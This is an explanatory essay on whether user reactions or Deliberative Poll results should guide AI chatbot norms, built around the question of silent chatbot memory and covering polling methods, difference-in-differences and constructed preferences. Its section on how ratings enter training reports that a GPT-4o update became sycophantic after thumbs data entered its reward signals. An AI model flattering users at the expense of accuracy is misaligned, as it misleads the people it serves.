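# How deliberation shifts opinions compared with snap reactions, and what that implies for AI norms

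## What counts as a snap reaction and what counts as a deliberated judgment

Companies that build AI chatbots can find out what people think of a chatbot's behavior in several ways. The cheapest is to record how users react while using the product, such as whether they tap the thumbs-up, complain or keep chatting. Some companies also sponsor public deliberations, in which a few hundred people representative of a country's population read about a question, discuss it and then fill in a questionnaire. The two methods can produce different results, and people disagree about which should carry more weight when a company sets rules for its chatbot.

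One such rule concerns whether a chatbot should draw on what a person told it in past conversations without letting the person know.

Suppose a user mentioned a nut allergy in March and asks for a cake recipe in June. The chatbot leaves out the almonds, and the user, pleased, taps the thumbs-up. She is approving the recipe, but the company could mistake her tap for approval of the chatbot's memory. If nobody told her that the chatbot keeps old conversations, her tap doesn't show whether she would be delighted or appalled to find out.

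A pollster could ask people directly whether chatbots should use their past conversations without telling them. The polling firm YouGov did this in four countries ahead of an event in October 2023, for Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that respondents rated a proposal that chatbots should use past conversations "to offer the best user experience, even if the user is not informed", on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). But a respondent may never have thought about the issue before, and about one in ten of the Americans who later took part in the event answered that they did not know.

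The third method was a weekend event where some of the same people read arguments for and against the proposal, discussed it in small groups, questioned experts and then rated it again.

The tap is a *reactive signal*, which is evidence of what people like or dislike, collected at or near the moment of use. Star ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, complaints and continued use are also reactive signals. The answer to the pollster is a *survey opinion*, which a person gives without preparation or discussion. A *deliberated judgment* is the opinion a person holds after receiving balanced information, discussing the issue with others and having time to weigh reasons. Survey opinions and deliberated judgments can both be about a *norm*, a general rule for how an AI system should behave, as opposed to a verdict on one response.

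Economists make a separate distinction between *stated preferences*, which are what people say they want, and *revealed preferences*, which are what their ratings or choices show they reward. Polls and deliberations both collect stated preferences. So if thumbs-up data favor silent memory and a deliberating group rejects it, the gap may be between what people say and what they do. In that case, a five-minute poll would have found the same gap without any deliberation.

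### How ratings enter training

User ratings can change a chatbot through a stage of training called reinforcement learning. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains, the model writes responses to a prompt, the developer scores them against a set of reward signals, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Users rate only a small fraction of responses, so developers train a second model, a reward model, to predict the rating a response would get. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta did this with the heart emoji that users can attach to a message. They took a million example conversations, marked each by whether the user had added a heart, and trained a model to estimate the chance that any response would get one. They then trained the chatbot to do well on that estimate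 and on separate scores for helpfulness and safety. Reactions to individual recipes can thus teach the chatbot something like a rule for all recipes, though the users who added hearts weren't choosing a rule.

AI developers differ in how much weight they give users' reactions. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried five signals for Meta's social chat characters: whether the user continued within ten minutes, hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down and written comments. They found these noisy and relied mainly on trained annotators, who compared responses for how engaging they were. Annotators are a mixed case because they follow guidelines and are not ordinary users, but they too judge individual responses. OpenAI considers ratings and usage when deciding whether to release a model. In April 2025 it added thumbs data to the reward signals for a GPT-4o update, then withdrew the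 update within days because the model had become more prone to *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

### How a Deliberative Poll works

A *minipublic* is a group that organizers select to mirror a population and bring together to learn about and discuss an issue. In a *Deliberative Poll*, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in 1988, the members answer the same questionnaire before and after they deliberate. Fishkin started from the premise that most people have little reason to study a public question closely, which social scientists call rational ignorance. Ordinary polls therefore pick up, in the words of the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, "surface impressions of sound bites and headlines".

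For the October 2023 event, which Meta called a Community Forum, YouGov recruited from its panels of people who had signed up to take surveys, instead of starting with the standard random sample. It matched and weighted them to resemble each country's adults on traits such as age, gender and education. In the United States, 4,082 people answered the first questionnaire, and 1,357 of them said they would be interested in a series of online discussions. The organizers invited 968 of these and kept the other 389 as a *control group* of similar people who would answer both questionnaires but not deliberate.

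Those who accepted could read a briefing, vetted by an advisory committee, that set out arguments for and against each proposal. Democracy Technologies, an outlet that observed the event, reports that it was 50 pages long. Participants then met by video in groups of about ten. *Navigating the Future of AI*, from Stanford's CDDRL (the research center that houses the lab), reports 166 groups. Software moderated the discussions. It kept a queue of speakers, cut each turn off at 45 seconds and prompted people who had stayed quiet. Each group drafted questions, and a panel of six experts answered the ones that drew the most votes. Afterwards, the participants filled in the questionnaire again, as did the controls, who had received no briefing and attended no sessions.

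This deliberation was less thorough than the word may suggest. The agenda held 38 proposals, and the two sessions lasted about three hours each, which leaves less than ten minutes per proposal, including the expert panels. The observer from Democracy Technologies saw rooms sit in silence because speakers did not realize they could give up unused time, and some participants kept their cameras off and said nothing. "Deliberated judgment" therefore means that people went through a procedure, regardless of how hard any one of them thought about chatbot memory. Teams at Meta and Stanford chose the topics, not the participants.

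The lab has since used the method on newer questions about AI. In October 2025 it ran a poll on AI regulation with 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, again with control groups (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*). In November, 503 people in the United States and India deliberated about AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, in a forum that six companies joined (Stanford CDDRL, *People Shaping AI*). Meta held its own forum that month on AI glasses and other wearables, and the lab's report again compared participants with controls (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026).

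A citizens' assembly is also a minipublic, but it runs longer, often over several weekends or months, and ends in recommendations that the members agree on or vote on. British Columbia's 2004 assembly spent most of a year on electoral reform and proposed a new voting system. The organizers of a Deliberative Poll don't ask members to agree. Each member answers alone, so researchers can compare the answers with the ones the same people gave earlier, which they can't do with an assembly's joint recommendations because those have no earlier version.

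### Measuring the change

People also change their minds for reasons that have nothing to do with the event. A data leak makes the news, or a respondent goes on thinking about a question because a survey raised it. The control group is there to catch such shifts. Write P₁ and P₂ for the participants' average rating before and after, and C₁ and C₂ for the control group's. The *difference in differences* is

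D = (P₂ − P₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

On the memory proposal, the American participants in the Community Forum fell 0.96, from 5.11 to 4.15, and the American controls fell 0.37, from 5.14 to 4.77, so D is about −0.59 (Chang and colleagues give −0.595 in their forum report). Without the controls, deliberation would have seemed to cause the participants' whole drop, even though more than a third of it also occurred among people who never took part.

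What the formula removes, and what it leaves in, is easier to see with three more symbols. Let e be the effect of the event, g the change the participants would have gone through without it, and h the change in the control group. Then P₂ − P₁ = e + g and C₂ − C₁ = h, which gives

D = e + (g − h)

If g equals h, then D is exactly the effect of the event. *Differences in Differences* (Cameron, 2024) states this condition as the assumption that both groups have the same trend over time. The groups may start from different levels, because subtracting each group's first answer removes the level. But the assumption is untestable, as ModernDiD's *Introduction to Difference-in-Differences* points out. In this case, g is how the participants' answers would have changed had they stayed at home, which can't be observed because they attended the event.

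The participants and controls may have differed here. Across the four countries, 38.9% of the people invited took part, while 73.8% of the controls returned the second questionnaire. Everyone in both groups had expressed interest in the discussions, which makes the groups more comparable, but participants also had to be willing to give up a weekend, while controls only had to fill in another survey. If the people who turned up tend to follow news about AI and would have shifted anyway, g − h is not zero and D includes their drift in the effect of deliberation. Turnout also matters for the lab's broader interpretation of its polls, that the changes show what the whole public would conclude if it had the chance to become informed. That interpretation assumes that the people who stayed away would respond to the arguments much as the people who came did.

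D also combines the effects of everything the participants did between the two questionnaires. They read, talked and listened to experts, and some tried a chatbot. The share of American participants who had ever used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 59.5% to 71.3%. Which of these effects D includes depends on what the controls do in the meantime. *The Lessons and Limitations of Experiments in Democratic Deliberation* (Gastil, 2018) describes a randomized trial on medical evidence by Carman and colleagues (2015), in which 961 people discussed the subject in one of four formats while 377 controls only read materials. The controls' knowledge scores also rose. Subtracting the change in a control group like that removes much of the effect of reading, so what remains comes mostly from the meetings. Meta's controls had nothing to read, so its figures cannot separate the effect of the briefing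 from that of the conversation.

D measures only *net change*, the movement of the group average. It doesn't measure *gross change*, the total movement of individuals, some of which cancels out. If forty participants move up two points, forty move down two and the controls don't move, D is zero even though eighty people have changed their minds.

### What differs besides thought

The before-and-after design compares people's survey opinions with their own deliberated judgments on the same question. It doesn't measure reactive signals such as a thumbs-up. Comparing deliberated judgments with those signals is harder, because any of six differences between them could explain a disagreement, and longer thought is only one of the six.

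1. One response or a general rule. The user with the allergy rated a recipe; the forum rated a proposal about chatbots in general. She can like the recipe and oppose silent memory without contradicting herself. The occasions differ too, since she brought up cake herself, while organizers write the proposals for a forum.

2. User or citizen. A user reacts to whether a response suits her. A citizen considers what should hold for everyone, including people who never open the product. Sponsors blur the two roles. Stanford CDDRL's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* promised companies both public guidance on difficult tradeoffs and foresight into what users want.

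3. Information. The user sees the response and usually knows little about what the company stores. Forum participants get a briefing and can question experts. The advantage does not run all one way, because the user has just experienced the thing she is rating, and about 40% of the forum's participants had never used a chatbot like ChatGPT when they first answered.

4. Time. A tap takes a second, and it comes while the benefit is fresh. The costs of a stored conversation, if there are any, may arrive months later. Participants in a forum have hours, spread over many proposals, and can consider harms that have not happened to them.

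5. Contact with others. People tap alone. In a group of ten they hear objections they would not have thought of, and they may also feel some pull to go along with the room.

6. Who is sampled. Only 1 to 3% of users leave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, according to earlier research cited by Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*. At Meta about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages drew a heart, and Han and colleagues found the hearts bunched in companionship, recommendations and personal writing. A forum has a filter of its own: of all the people YouGov first interviewed in the four countries, 9.4% ended up taking part. Hearts come disproportionately from people in a warm conversation, and forum answers from people willing to spend a weekend talking about AI.

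## Three views on which should guide AI behavior

A company could find that users give high ratings to answers that draw on their old conversations, while a citizens' forum opposes using those conversations without telling people. Some political theorists would have the company follow the forum. The heads of Meta and OpenAI have argued for trusting users. Research in psychology casts doubt on an assumption both sides tend to make, that people already have a preference about undisclosed use of their conversations and the company only needs the right method to find it.

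### Deliberated judgment should guide norms

Fishkin developed this argument for elections and public policy, and others have since applied it to AI. It runs roughly as follows.

1. On most questions of policy, most people have little information and have hardly considered the other side, so what they say on the spot is weak evidence of what they would want if they understood the question.
2. People who receive balanced information, and weigh it with others who disagree, form opinions that rest on better grounds.
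3. If those people resemble the public, their opinions show roughly what the public would think under the same conditions.
4. Whoever makes a rule for the public should give more weight to what it would think if informed than to what it happens to think now.
5. So whoever writes the rules for a chatbot should give more weight to deliberated judgments than to ratings or ordinary polls.

In *Nation in a Room*, Fishkin gives three reasons to distrust snap answers. The first is the rational ignorance that led him to devise Deliberative Polls. The second is that people dislike admitting they have no opinion. When the researcher George Bishop asked Americans about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act of 1975", they offered views on it. The third is that people who discuss politics mostly do so with others like themselves. Before a Danish Deliberative Poll on joining the euro, supporters and opponents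 had each learned the facts that favored their own side. By the end of the weekend, they had learned the other side's facts too.

Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, set five conditions for a discussion to count as deliberation. Participants support their arguments with reasonably accurate facts, answer arguments with counterarguments, listen and speak with civility, judge arguments on their merits rather than by who makes them, and consider every view that a significant part of the population holds. None of these conditions concerns the conclusion, so a group could meet all five and either support or oppose silent memory.

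Fishkin's best example of an opinion improving under these conditions comes from a 2003 Deliberative Poll on American foreign policy. At the start, 19% of participants knew that foreign aid made up 1% or less of the federal budget, and a majority wanted to cut it. After deliberating, 64% knew this, and a majority wanted to increase it. Fishkin asks what a member of Congress should do if she knows that her constituents want to cut foreign aid but greatly overestimate its size. He recommends that she do what they would support if they were well informed, rather than follow their current wishes or her own judgment, and reports that the politicians he has asked agree.

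Fishkin and Luskin claim only that such informed opinions have "some recommending force" for policymakers and the public, not that the opinions are binding. People who did not take part may still ask why they should defer to those who did.

Advocates of public input into AI add other reasons. In *Let the Public Govern AI*, Siu (2025), the associate director of Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, writes that companies set rules behind closed doors and fix them after something has gone wrong, so the public can only react to failures. She wants people to help write the rules beforehand. In 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) worked with the AI company Anthropic to train a model on principles gathered from about 1,000 Americans. CIP favored written principles partly because ordinary people can understand and contribute to them, which is hard to do with a reward model trained on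 a million heart reactions.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026) that a rule is legitimate when it rests on justifications that people can evaluate. This argument for deliberation holds even if everyone is perfectly informed, because a thumbs-up comes without a reason that others could examine or dispute.

Foreign aid is an easy case for Fishkin, though, because people were wrong about a number and it was fairly clear which way learning the right one should move their opinions. Silent memory is only partly like that. A user may not know that the chatbot keeps her conversations, and a briefing can fix this, but it can't settle how much privacy she should give up for convenience. If her view on that also shifts, the argument depends on the discussion having improved her judgment, which a quiz can't show.

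### Reactions are the better evidence

No single author has set out the opposing case in full, but economists and AI developers have supplied its parts.

1. What people choose when they have to live with the result is better evidence of what they value than what they say when nothing depends on it.
2. Real use brings out benefits and faults that nobody foresees in a discussion.
3. Reactions come from the people who use the chatbot, in far greater numbers and variety than any forum can seat.
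4. In discussion, people lean toward positions that are easy to defend to others, which may not be the ones they would live by.
5. So whoever writes the rules for a chatbot should give more weight to reactions than to deliberated judgments.

The economic part goes back to Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to describe consumers by what they buy at given prices and incomes, without needing to know what they think. A shopper who buys the cheap coffee gives up the fair-trade one, but she can tell a pollster that she prefers fair-trade without giving up anything.

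By this standard a thumbs-up is also poor evidence, because the user gives up nothing to click it. Continued use and paid subscriptions are better evidence because they take time or money. A further condition comes from early economic theories of choice, which assumed that people know all their options and what will come of each, as the psychologist Paul Slovic notes in his 1995 review, *The Construction of Preference*. The user with the nut allergy, who was never told about the memory, doesn't meet that condition.

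Developers tend to rely on experience more than on economic theory. Asked about keeping people's relationships with AI healthy in Patel's spring 2025 interview *Mark Zuckerberg*, the head of Meta said, "People are smart. They know what's valuable in their lives." In his experience, when a designer thinks a use is bad but the user finds it valuable, the user is usually right and the designer hasn't yet understood why. Ruling out uses in advance therefore often destroys value. On this view, a forum that condemned AI companions after a weekend's discussion would be repeating the designer's mistake. Patel was mostly sympathetic, but he doubted that people who use TikTok would say they are happy with how much time they spend on it. Revealed and stated preferences diverge in that case, and it isn't obvious that the revealed one should take priority.

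Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar argument at a conference in April 2025. In The Singju Post's *Transcript of OpenAI's Sam Altman on the Future of AI* (2025), his interviewer proposed a small summit of ethicists and technologists to agree on safety limits. Altman was more interested in what hundreds of millions of users want than in "small elite summits". He gave the example of image generation, where OpenAI had loosened its restrictions because, he said, the elites in the room had misjudged what people wanted and could not point to real-world harm. When the interviewer objected that hundreds of millions of people may not see where their next step leads, Altman replied that a hundred people in a room can miss it too.

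Altman was objecting to a panel of experts, however, and a minipublic isn't one. He wanted AI to talk with everyone about their values, not simply count their clicks, and to ask people who want something whether they have considered how it looks from another person's position. This is close to deliberation, with a chatbot in place of the other participants.

OpenAI's other reason for learning from users is that it can't anticipate everything. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* describes safety as a science that learns from releasing systems step by step, "rather than just theoretical principles". *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), about the company's published rules for its models, adds that real usage includes many unusual cases that "only show up at scale". *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports an example from that summer, when staff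 using a model built for long tasks ran into failures that OpenAI's tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

This is good evidence that developers learn things from use that they would not learn from discussion. But here they learned what the model did. Discovering more edge cases would not tell them whether people *want* a chatbot to remember them silently. A developer could, without contradiction, take its norms from a forum and rely on deployment to learn whether the model follows them.

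Some experimental evidence supports the claim that people say what sounds good in company. Slovic describes a 1993 study in which he and three colleagues had people compare cleaner air with a better computer. People tended to choose the air, but when asked to put a money value on each improvement, they tended to value the computer more, and 41% reversed their preference in this way. Slovic's explanation is that choosing calls for reasons, and there are nobler reasons for wanting clean air. Being in a group of ten strangers on a video call might strengthen the tendency to choose the nobler option.

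The study is awkward for defenders of ratings, though, because people gave the nobler answer when choosing between two options, and some chatbot companies collect this kind of choice. Needing a good reason can evidently shape an answer even without discussion.

In practice OpenAI combines the two kinds of evidence. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave and changed some of its rules as a result. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) collected the values behind people's rankings of chatbot responses so that developers can see why a crowd preferred one response. This partly meets Landemore's demand for reasons. OpenAI's account of its Model Spec also commits the company to optimizing for users' benefit and not for "non-beneficial time-on-site". OpenAI can't keep that commitment by measuring only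 time spent, because it also needs to know whether the time benefited users.

### People construct their preferences as they answer

Slovic's own conclusion is unwelcome to both camps. He wrote about consumer, environmental and medical decisions, but his argument also applies to chatbots.

1. If people had a settled preference on a question, different but equivalent ways of asking would bring out the same one.
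2. On complex or unfamiliar questions, equivalent ways of asking often bring out opposite preferences, sometimes in the same person.
3. So on such questions people do not simply report a preference. They put one together as they answer, from whatever the procedure brings to mind.
4. For most people, how a chatbot should behave is a complex and unfamiliar question.
5. So neither a rating nor a deliberated judgment earns its authority by uncovering what people really want, and anyone who relies on one has to defend the procedure that produced it.

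The classic demonstration took place on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered gamblers pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. On average they pay the same:

11/12 × 12 − 1/12 × 24 = 9 chips

2/12 × 79 − 10/12 × 5 = 9 chips

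The gamblers chose the two bets about equally often. Later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot.

To see why this is a problem, write H for the safer bet, L for the long shot, and C(H) and C(L) for a gambler's prices. If her price for a bet is what the bet is worth to her, she is indifferent between the two. Using ~ for "is indifferent to" and > for "is preferred to", her answers give

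C(H) ~ H > L ~ C(L) > C(H)

which is a circle. Either her preferences really are circular, or choosing and pricing do not measure the same thing. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated the two possibilities in 1990. They picked a sum of cash that lay between a person's two prices and had her choose between the cash and each bet. Only 10% of the reversals turned out to be circular. In nearly two-thirds, people had priced the long shot above the cash and then took the cash when they could have had the bet.

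In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the result. They used money incentives and controlled for thirteen possible flaws, but the reversals persisted.

People's answers to public policy questions also depend on how they are asked. When asked to choose between two road safety programs, 67% of respondents chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other respondents saw the programs with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the program that saved more lives.

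Slovic argues that each way of asking directs people's attention to something different. Naming a price makes them think about amounts of money. Choosing makes them look for the most important difference, because they can use it to justify their choice. By the same reasoning, rating a recipe would draw attention to the recipe, and rating a proposal that says "even if the user is not informed" would draw attention to the user's ignorance. The two procedures could then give different results about silent memory without either having mismeasured a preference people already held.

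The argument is weakest where it infers from inconsistent answers that people had no prior preference. Slovic opens with a comparison, from Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler, between preferences and an umpire's calls. People may have values that they report with some error, as they might a body temperature. They may know their values directly. Or there may be nothing to report until somebody asks, as with the umpire who says pitches "ain't nothing till I call them". The casino results rule out error-free reporting, but they fit both preferences constructed in answering and real preferences reported inaccurately. Slovic himself mentions later experiments in which reversals disappeared, in markets where people traded repeatedly, got feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency. A defender of reactions can take this as a sign that experience brings people to a stable preference, but it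 might only teach them to be consistent.

People probably also construct some preferences more than others when asked about them. The user had a firm preference for a cake without nuts long before a chatbot asked, but she may well have formed her view on silent memory during the survey.

Fishkin concedes much of this. He ran Deliberative Polls for Texas electric companies on future sources of power because most customers had no stable opinion to report, and he has no doubt that many of their final views replaced non-opinions. Elsewhere, he and Luskin describe participants as realizing that their first positions "were not where they really wanted to be", which sounds more like discovering an opinion than forming one. His main claim holds in both cases. It can be true that the public would oppose silent memory after a weekend of deliberation, even if nobody held that opinion beforehand. But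 it is then harder to explain why the verdict from this weekend should count for more than one from a longer event with a different briefing.

Slovic still thinks some ways of shaping preferences are better than others. He quotes the advice he gave with Robin Gregory and Lichtenstein on valuing the environment, that researchers should work as architects who build "a defensible expression of value" and not as archaeologists who dig one up. He also cites the philosopher Douglas MacLean on doctors who help patients decide about treatment. If a doctor's explanation partly creates the patient's preference, the doctor can't just present the facts and step back, but has to help build the preference openly and without dominating the patient. A company is in much the same position when it briefs a forum on its own product or decides which buttons users see.

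Fishkin and Luskin's five conditions could serve as a defense of that kind, since a preference based on accurate facts and a fair hearing for each side seems better founded than one based on a headline. Lazar and Manuali (2024) suggest a different defense in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*. They argue that people with competing interests and values need fair and transparent procedures to reconcile them, and that AI systems that summarize opinions or predict votes should not replace those procedures. On this account, a deliberated rule deserves respect because of how people made it, whether or not it matches what they wanted before. That counts against Altman's idea of having AI learn everyone's values, and against the first stage of Landemore's plan, in which chatbots would consult the world's users and draft a global constitution for AI. Landemore treats that draft as provisional, though,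 for human deliberation to correct or replace.

### Where the views part

Much of this disagreement is factual. If deliberation hardly changes opinions, a company can save money by running a poll instead. Fishkin and Luskin call the argument behind this the "extenuationist" objection, which holds that people can use simple cues to reach roughly the opinions they would hold if informed. Large shifts in opinion would refute the objection, but they would not show that the new opinions are better, because Slovic's research would also lead one to expect large shifts.

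Why people change their minds therefore matters more than how far they move. If they change because they learned that the chatbot stores their conversations, that supports Fishkin's argument. But if they simply followed the group's leaning, perhaps to a more extreme position, that supports the suspicion that deliberation favors views that sound good in company.

How long changes in opinion last also matters. Eleven months after the first Deliberative Poll, on crime in Britain, Fishkin's team found participants even better informed than at the end of the event, but that finding concerns their knowledge rather than their opinions. Opinions that slid back within weeks would be hard to describe as what people had wanted all along. Someone who defends deliberation as a fair procedure could still accept that, much as a jury's verdict stands even if a juror later has doubts.

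Results about foreign aid may not carry over to chatbots. In Denmark in 2000, deliberation did not appreciably change how people intended to vote on the euro. Fishkin and Luskin presume this was because six earlier referendums on European matters had already informed them. Chatbot users might be similarly well informed, since many use the product every day, but they might misunderstand what happens to their data, much as the Americans misjudged the aid budget.

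Reactions and deliberated judgments also have not been shown to conflict. A fair test would need users who know about the memory and can switch it off. If they switched it off, their behavior would match the judgment of a forum that opposed silent memory, and the company would not have to choose between the two.

Evidence can't settle some other disagreements. Zuckerberg gives the benefit of the doubt to what users want now, while Fishkin gives it to what they would want after hearing the other side, so the two could agree on every fact about silent memory and still recommend different rules. Another question is whether the process is fair when companies sponsor the forum, write the agenda and own the ratings. Some rules also affect people who don't use the product. If the user's March conversation also mentioned her sister's illness, the sister has an interest in what the chatbot remembers,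 but the user's thumbs-up ratings won't reflect it.

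## How far deliberation moves opinions, and in which direction

Most of the evidence on how far deliberation moves opinions comes from Deliberative Polls about politics. In his 2009 book *When the People Speak*, Fishkin counted the changes in nine national polls using 58 indices, which are scores that combine answers to related questions. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants’ opinions* reports that 72% of the indices changed significantly between first contact and the end of the event.

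This suggests that deliberation usually coincides with some change, but it's a poor guide to how much. An average change is statistically significant when it is too large to be a plausible accident of sampling, and that threshold falls as more people take part. If there are n participants, and their individual changes have a standard deviation of s, the average change is significant at the usual 5% level once it exceeds about

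2 × s / √n

Suppose the standard deviation of individual opinion changes, s, is 3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. With 350 participants, the average change must then exceed about 0.32 points to be statistically significant. With 6,000, the threshold is less than 0.08. In a 2019 poll on American politics, participants moved an average of 0.13 points on the environment and 1.17 points on immigration, and the researchers reported both changes as significant. Counting significant changes gives both the same weight. Fishkin's count also compares participants only with their own earlier answers, not with a control group.

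The results for the other 28% of indices are still useful. Fishkin argues that a view that survives a serious hearing of the other side deserves more weight than it did before. A company whose forum results matched its poll would at least know that it could trust the poll on that question, though it would have had to pay for the forum to find out.

### Two polls in detail

In October 1999, two weeks before Australians voted on becoming a republic, 347 people from a random telephone sample of 1,220 spent a weekend in Canberra discussing the proposal. It would have replaced the Queen and her governor-general with a president chosen by Parliament. Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues report in *Deliberation and Referendum Voting* that support for it rose from 57% to 73% over the weekend.

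The ballot question was yes-or-no, but participants were split among three options. At first, 51.5% most wanted a president elected directly by the people, 27.5% wanted to keep the existing system, and 21% preferred the model on the ballot. By the end, 64% preferred the ballot model, while support for direct election had fallen to 20.5% and for the existing system to 15.7%. Many participants apparently came to think that an election would make the presidency political, and the share who wanted a president from outside politics rose from 53% to 88%. Participants also dropped some mistaken beliefs. The share who thought the Australian flag would have to change fell from 59% to 8% over the weekend.

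A weakness is that Luskin and colleagues don't compare the 16-point rise with a control group, although they arranged to survey the people who had stayed away and a separate national sample after the referendum. The referendum result provides a rough check. Among those who stayed away, 51% had favored the proposal when first interviewed, but only 45% of voters supported it in the referendum. So if national opinion was moving, it was probably moving toward No while the participants moved toward Yes, and subtracting the national trend would make the effect larger.

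Luskin and colleagues conclude that the proposal would have passed if the whole electorate had learned and thought more about it. They concede that other experts or participants might have produced a different margin, but they point to eight regional polls on electric utilities, where the results were similar even though the panels and briefings varied. This offers some reassurance about the method, but less about the Australian result, which depended on persuading people to give up direct election, the option most of them had started with.

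America in One Room was held in Dallas over a weekend in September 2019. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, recruited 526 registered voters to attend and another 844 as a control group, who only filled in questionnaires. Both groups rated their support for 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, focus on the 26 that most divided the parties. On each of these, at least 15% of Democrats started at one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans at the other, and most of each party leaned toward the same end as its extreme members. The average ratings on five of them changed as follows.

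| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 |
| Keep protecting people brought to the US illegally as children | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.64 → 6.11 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.94 | 3.5 → 2.96 |

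Some of these changes are very large for a single weekend. Democratic support for the newborn bond fell from 62% to 21%, and Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. Across all 26 proposals, the Republican average moved by about 1.1 points and the Democratic average by about 0.7. The average gap between the parties shrank from 3.9 points to 3.0. The control group hardly moved, and on 20 of the 26 proposals the parties converged significantly more among participants who deliberated. The 0.59-point fall on silent memory in Meta's forum is not unusually large compared with these shifts.

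But these were the proposals on which the parties had the most room to converge. They moved significantly closer on only five of the other 21. On the Green New Deal they moved slightly further apart, because support fell more among Republicans than among Democrats. The convergence in this forum is therefore not enough reason to expect the same from a forum on a less partisan subject.

### Movement that averages hide

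Suppose five people rate silent memory from 0 to 10, before and after a weekend of discussion.

| Person | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 6 | +4 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Carla | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| Dev | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| Ella | 8 | 7 | −1 |

The average is 5 both times, so the net change is zero. But four of the five people changed their answers, for a gross change of 8 points.

In the Danish poll on the euro in 2000, support rose from 45% to 56% and opposition from 37% to 43%, according to Involve. Among people who had an opinion, support rose only from about 55% to 57%, which fits Fishkin and Luskin's description of a vote that deliberation hardly changed. But nearly all the undecided participants picked a side, and at least a fifth of all participants changed their minds more than once. In Australia, too, more people changed their views than the rise in the Yes vote suggests.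 Support for the ballot model as a first choice rose by 43 points, so at least 43% of participants must have changed their first choice.

If the company wants to find out which rule the public would favor, it needs the average. Gross change matters if the company wants to know how firm people's first answers were. If many people switch sides in both directions, those answers can't have been very firm, as Slovic's work on constructed preferences would suggest.

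### Whether deliberation leans one way

Critics have suspected that organizers use deliberation to steer people toward their own politics. Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, saw the deliberation movement as "a power grab by the articulate class". Critics on the left have made the complaint too. When AmericaSpeaks ran forums on the federal budget in 2010, the economist Dean Baker pointed to a conservative funder and called the forums propaganda.

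If deliberation favored certain values, opinions should drift the same way on one subject after another. In *Is Deliberation Neutral?* (2010), Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger looked for such a drift in 65 statements from Deliberative Polls in the United States, Britain, Australia and Denmark. Coders who did not know the hypotheses rated how liberal or conservative each statement was, and how strongly it expressed four other values. Each statement was also scored by its change in agreement, so one that went from 36% to 51% scored +15. The researchers then checked whether agreement rose more for statements that expressed a given value.

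Participants showed no lean toward liberal or conservative statements, with a correlation of 0.02, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They moved somewhat toward cosmopolitan statements, which favor cooperation across borders (0.21). There were weaker signs of movement toward egalitarian (0.17) and collectivist (0.11) statements, but neither correlation was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Even the cosmopolitan correlation would account for only about 4% of the variation in how opinions changed.

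The lean was stronger on questions of fact. Among 25 statements about how the world works, such as whether free trade creates jobs, the correlations rose to 0.43 for cosmopolitan views and 0.53 for collectivist ones. This could reflect learning, if those claims are better supported, or a slant in the briefings, and the correlations don't show which.

The 65 statements include none on which opinion held steady, because Stanford had published only those on which it changed significantly. This is a serious gap, since leaving out the middle of a distribution tends to make correlations look stronger than they are. Sixty-five statements are also too few to detect a slight lean, so the liberal-conservative result rules out only a strong political bias.

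America in One Room also provides little evidence that deliberation consistently moves opinions in one political direction. Participants moved left on immigration and foreign policy but right on the economy, where Democrats worried about the national debt and about imposing one minimum wage on places with very different costs. The subject seems to matter more than any general tendency, so asking whether deliberation makes people more liberal doesn't help much in predicting how a forum would judge silent memory.

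### Reordering, spread and softening

Researchers disagree about whether discussion brings people closer together or drives them apart. *Deliberation and polarization* (Caluwaerts, Bernaerts and colleagues) attributes some of this disagreement to differences in what researchers study, from three-person laboratory groups to town halls with hundreds of people, and in what they mean by polarization. According to *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026), that review covered eighty papers, which split about evenly between increases and decreases in polarization.

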